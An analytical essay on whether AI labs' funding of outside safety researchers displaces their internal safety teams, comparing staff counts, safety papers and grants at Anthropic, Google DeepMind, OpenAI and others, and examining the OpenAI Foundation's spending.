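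Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the industry's safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, puts the total at about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat notes that Olson didn't disclose how the staff were counted.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people across the field work full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. These figures are based on "an intuitive guess" made after looking at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work. The technical total includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, or 90 people (15%) across the four companies. The UK AI Security Institute had 50 people.

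Several readers thought the figures for the labs were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. The author agreed that the count could miss many lab employees who work on safety only some of the time. The count also covers a narrower range of work than Kolter's figure, which helps explain why OpenAI has 15 safety staff in one source and 200 in another. If the four labs in Olson's column have 373 safety staff and about 510 technical researchers work elsewhere, the labs' share is 42%. But this compares a broad count of lab staff with a narrow count of outsiders, so it probably overstates the labs' share.

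The count can't show whether a particular lab's team has grown or shrunk, because the author assumed that each organisation had always been its current size. In the count, OpenAI therefore has 15 technical safety staff in every year since 2016, including the ten months when its Superalignment team existed.

Outsiders would have little chance of detecting even complete displacement from figures this rough. Anthropic pays its residents $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and at that rate OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project would employ 15 to 21 people for a year. If OpenAI had taken the whole grant from safety salaries, a safety staff of 200 would have fallen to about 180.

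### Comparing labs

The public evidence is poor, but it suggests that labs that support outside researchers have larger safety teams than labs that don't. If labs were using grants as a cheap replacement for safety teams, we might expect those teams to be smaller.

In its 2025 assessment, the Future of Life Institute identified Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as the three labs that supported outside researchers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each provided many mentors for MATS, while OpenAI provided one. The institute listed money or model credits from Anthropic and OpenAI, but not from Google DeepMind.

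A year later the institute covered nine companies and again found funding or mentoring only at those three. To compare research output, it extended Zach Stein-Perlman's list of papers relevant to extreme risks. The table shows these findings alongside the staff estimates for six of the companies.

| Lab | Support for outside researchers in the 2026 edition | Safety papers, January 2023 to May 2026 | Estimated safety staff |
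|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fellowship, mentors, model credits | 46 | 40 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Mentors, and a fund that may not exist | 40 | 30 in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Alignment Project grant, mentors, model credits | 28 | 15 in 2025; about 200 in 2026 on a broader definition |
| Meta | No funding or mentoring; early access for evaluators | 9 | 5 in 2025 |
| xAI | None | 0 | 2 or 3 in 2026 |
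| Z.ai | No funding or mentoring; open-weight models | 0 | "10+" in 2026, on product safety |

Of the three companies missing from the table, Alibaba had four papers and DeepSeek and Mistral had none. So the three labs that support outsiders are also the three with the most safety papers. If outside support and research output were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 84.

The paper counts are an imperfect measure of internal capacity. A lab can do a lot of safety work without publishing it, and Anthropic's total may include papers by its fellows, which would create some of the pattern. The institute's grades would be a worse measure, because its reviewers consider a company's support for outsiders when they grade it.

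The record of outside support has errors too. The 2026 edition credits Google DeepMind with a fund that gives away $5 million to $15 million a year, based on a third-party website. Granted AI, a grants database, removed its entry for the fund because it couldn't confirm the fund with an official source. Google DeepMind has confirmed the multi-agent fund of up to $10 million that it shares with several partners, but it announced that fund eight days after the institute stopped collecting evidence. The entries also omit OpenAI's Safety Fellowship and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, to which all three labs have contributed.

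These errors don't change the list of labs that support outside researchers, but they make it hard to say which lab supports them most. Anthropic is the most likely candidate. The more than 200 fellows it has taken would cost about $25 million at its 2026 rates. It also has the most papers but may not have the largest safety staff. If OpenAI accounts for 200 of the 373 people in Olson's count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together have only about 170.

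The ranking also depends on whether open-weight models count as support. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral publish them but give outsiders no grants.

A lab's concern about safety could raise both its outside and inside spending, so a positive correlation between the two doesn't refute displacement. Suppose that, without displacement, every lab would spend $20 on internal safety work for each $1 it gives outsiders. A lab that gives $1 million would then spend $20 million internally, and one that gives $10 million would spend $200 million. If each dollar of grants instead displaces a dollar of internal work, the labs spend $19 million and $190 million. The second lab's internal budget is ten times the first's in both cases, so an observer can't determine whether *d* is 0 or 1 by comparing the two labs.

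Wealth could also explain some of the pattern, but it doesn't explain Meta, which could easily afford both grants and a large safety team.

The comparison is better evidence against the idea that labs use grants to avoid having a safety team at all. Every one of the nine companies that funds outside researchers also publishes its own safety research. xAI has neither funded outside researchers nor built much of a safety team. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful team there, and *AI labs can boost external safety research*, an earlier list of what labs had done for outside researchers, lists nothing for xAI.

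### OpenAI over time

Studying one lab over several years avoids some of the differences that complicate comparisons between companies. OpenAI started programmes to fund outside researchers and closed internal teams in the same period, but the grants can't explain the cuts because they were so small compared with the computing power it had promised its Superalignment team.

OpenAI also lost the most safety staff when it was giving little money to outside researchers. By August 2024, nearly half of its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left, according to a former researcher quoted in Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI had already awarded the Fast Grants, but it did not make its grant to the Alignment Project until 18 months later.

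The Future of Life Institute's list has 12 safety papers from OpenAI in 2024, 9 in 2025 and 5 in the first five months of 2026. The dip in 2025 came between OpenAI's two main grants. This timing is weak evidence because papers appear months after the work behind them, but it doesn't support the idea that outside spending reduces inside spending. At Anthropic, safety papers rose from 11 in 2024 to 20 in 2025, the year its fellowship began admitting large numbers of people.

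OpenAI has since begun to spend much more on monitoring its own models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company now monitors everything its Astra model does, and all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Monitoring adds a 20% overhead, though OpenAI hasn't said how much computing this applies to. At that rate, it would spend $7.5 million to monitor $37.5 million worth of computing, which is less than 0.2% of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026.

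Internal safety spending has probably risen since the Alignment Project grant. It might have risen by $7.5 million more without the grant, but that difference would matter little compared with the new spending.

### Whether grants make cuts easier to defend

A grant could also hurt an internal team without taking any of its money. Executives who want to move chips from safety to products may find it easier if they can tell staff, directors and journalists that the company still pays for safety research elsewhere. The resulting cut could be much larger than the grant. If a $7.5 million grant made the difference in a decision to cut $75 million from internal work, *d* would be 10. OpenAI's grants could have this effect despite their small size, because a small grant may be just as useful to a spokesperson as a large one.

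In February 2026, the month of its grant to the Alignment Project, OpenAI confirmed that it had moved the members of its Mission Alignment team to other jobs (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). The timing looks suspicious, but UK AISI's timetable is a more likely explanation for the grant's date than OpenAI's need for good news, because UK AISI announced its new partners together with its first 60 awards.

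OpenAI's public defence of closing its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams also gives limited support to the idea that outside spending reduces inside spending. Kolter explained in court that other OpenAI teams were doing some of the research, and the explanation did not involve grants.

When the Future of Life Institute's survey asked companies whether they had a plan to keep artificial general intelligence controllable and safe, OpenAI described its own research, then added that its nonprofit had committed $25 billion to health and to "technical solutions to AI resilience". It presented this as a complement to its internal work. Still, a reader who wanted to know what the company itself was doing would get a very large figure that isn't the company's safety budget.

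Internal emails or board papers from the weeks before a closure would be much better evidence. The charge would be hard to deny if an executive had written that the company could close a team because outsiders would continue its research, but it would look weak if executives had discussed only chips and products. Lawsuits sometimes force companies to hand over such documents. Without them, a researcher could check whether executives began to cite grants only after closing a team, and whether the legislators who heard about the grants then stopped asking about staff.

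### Hiring from outside groups

Labs can also weaken outside research by hiring the people they fund. OpenAI says its Safety Fellowship is meant to support independent research and develop "the next generation of talent". Anthropic's fellowship has supplied roughly 70 full-time safety staff in under two years.

Anthropic's hires from its fellowship are a large number for such a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of technical safety researchers grows by 21% a year. If the group of roughly 510 researchers outside the labs grew at that rate, it would add about 107 people a year. Those hires alone are more than a third of that number.

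The real loss is smaller, because many of these fellows might not have entered the field without the programme. But a lab presumably hires the fellows it rates most highly, so outside groups may lose more talent than one would expect from the numbers alone.

Losing a few people can badly hurt a small group. In the 2025 count, Transluce had 15 technical staff and Apollo Research had 19. If OpenAI hired two of Transluce's technical staff, it would add 1% to a safety staff of 200, while Transluce would lose 13% of its own. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors include a cool-off period, which should reduce this risk for those groups, but such a period would be hard to include in a fellowship meant partly to recruit staff.

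Mentoring fellows takes time from the lab's own staff, who recoup it only if the fellow's research proves useful or the fellow joins them. A four-month fellowship may therefore displace internal work while it runs but add to it for years afterward.

### The OpenAI Foundation's money

The largest future source of outside funding connected to a lab may be the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left the Foundation with shares then worth about $130 billion. In March 2026 the Foundation promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year, the first part of its $25 billion commitment. Its AI resilience programme includes what OpenAI calls "AI Model Safety", which covers independent testing, industry standards and basic research on preventing or detecting safety problems. Fortune (2026) reported that Wojciech Zaremba, one of the few co-founders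 who had remained at OpenAI, moved to the Foundation to lead the programme.

It is unclear how much of the $1 billion will go to model safety. Some of the Foundation's biggest announced grants have other purposes. It gave $40.5 million to community nonprofits in December 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 more nonprofits that share $50 million for community services, the arts and local journalism. These grants don't fund AI safety research, so it is a mistake to count them as part of OpenAI's safety spending.

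The Foundation's budget is largely separate from the company's. When the Foundation sells shares to another investor and gives away the proceeds, the company's cash doesn't change, though it would fall if the company bought the shares back. OpenAI announced the $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, by contrast, as the company's own grant. A grant from the Foundation is therefore less likely than one from the company to come directly out of the safety team's budget.

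Outside spending is also easier to trace. OpenAI's nonprofit has to file a public tax return that lists its grants. Fortune (2026) used such a return to report that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. The company doesn't have to publish anything similar about its internal safety spending, so the public may soon know far more about OpenAI's outside spending.

Even with separate budgets, outside spending could reduce inside spending, because OpenAI's leaders can react to what the Foundation pays for. If a tenth of the promised $1 billion went to model safety, $100 million would be available. At the rates Anthropic pays its residents, 200 safety employees cost $70 million to $100 million a year, not counting computing costs. With that much outside testing available, an executive could plausibly decide that OpenAI needed fewer testers of its own.

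The Foundation could guard against this better than most donors, since it controls the company and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's safety practices. It could ask OpenAI to report its internal safety spending each year, broken down by type of work. Total headcount wouldn't be enough to show whether grants had displaced internal spending. Mentat reports that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026, so the safety staff could shrink as a share of the company for reasons unrelated to grants. Displacement would be a more likely explanation if internal spending grew more slowly on work that outsiders can also do, such as dangerous-capability tests, than on work they can't, such as monitoring OpenAI's own agents.
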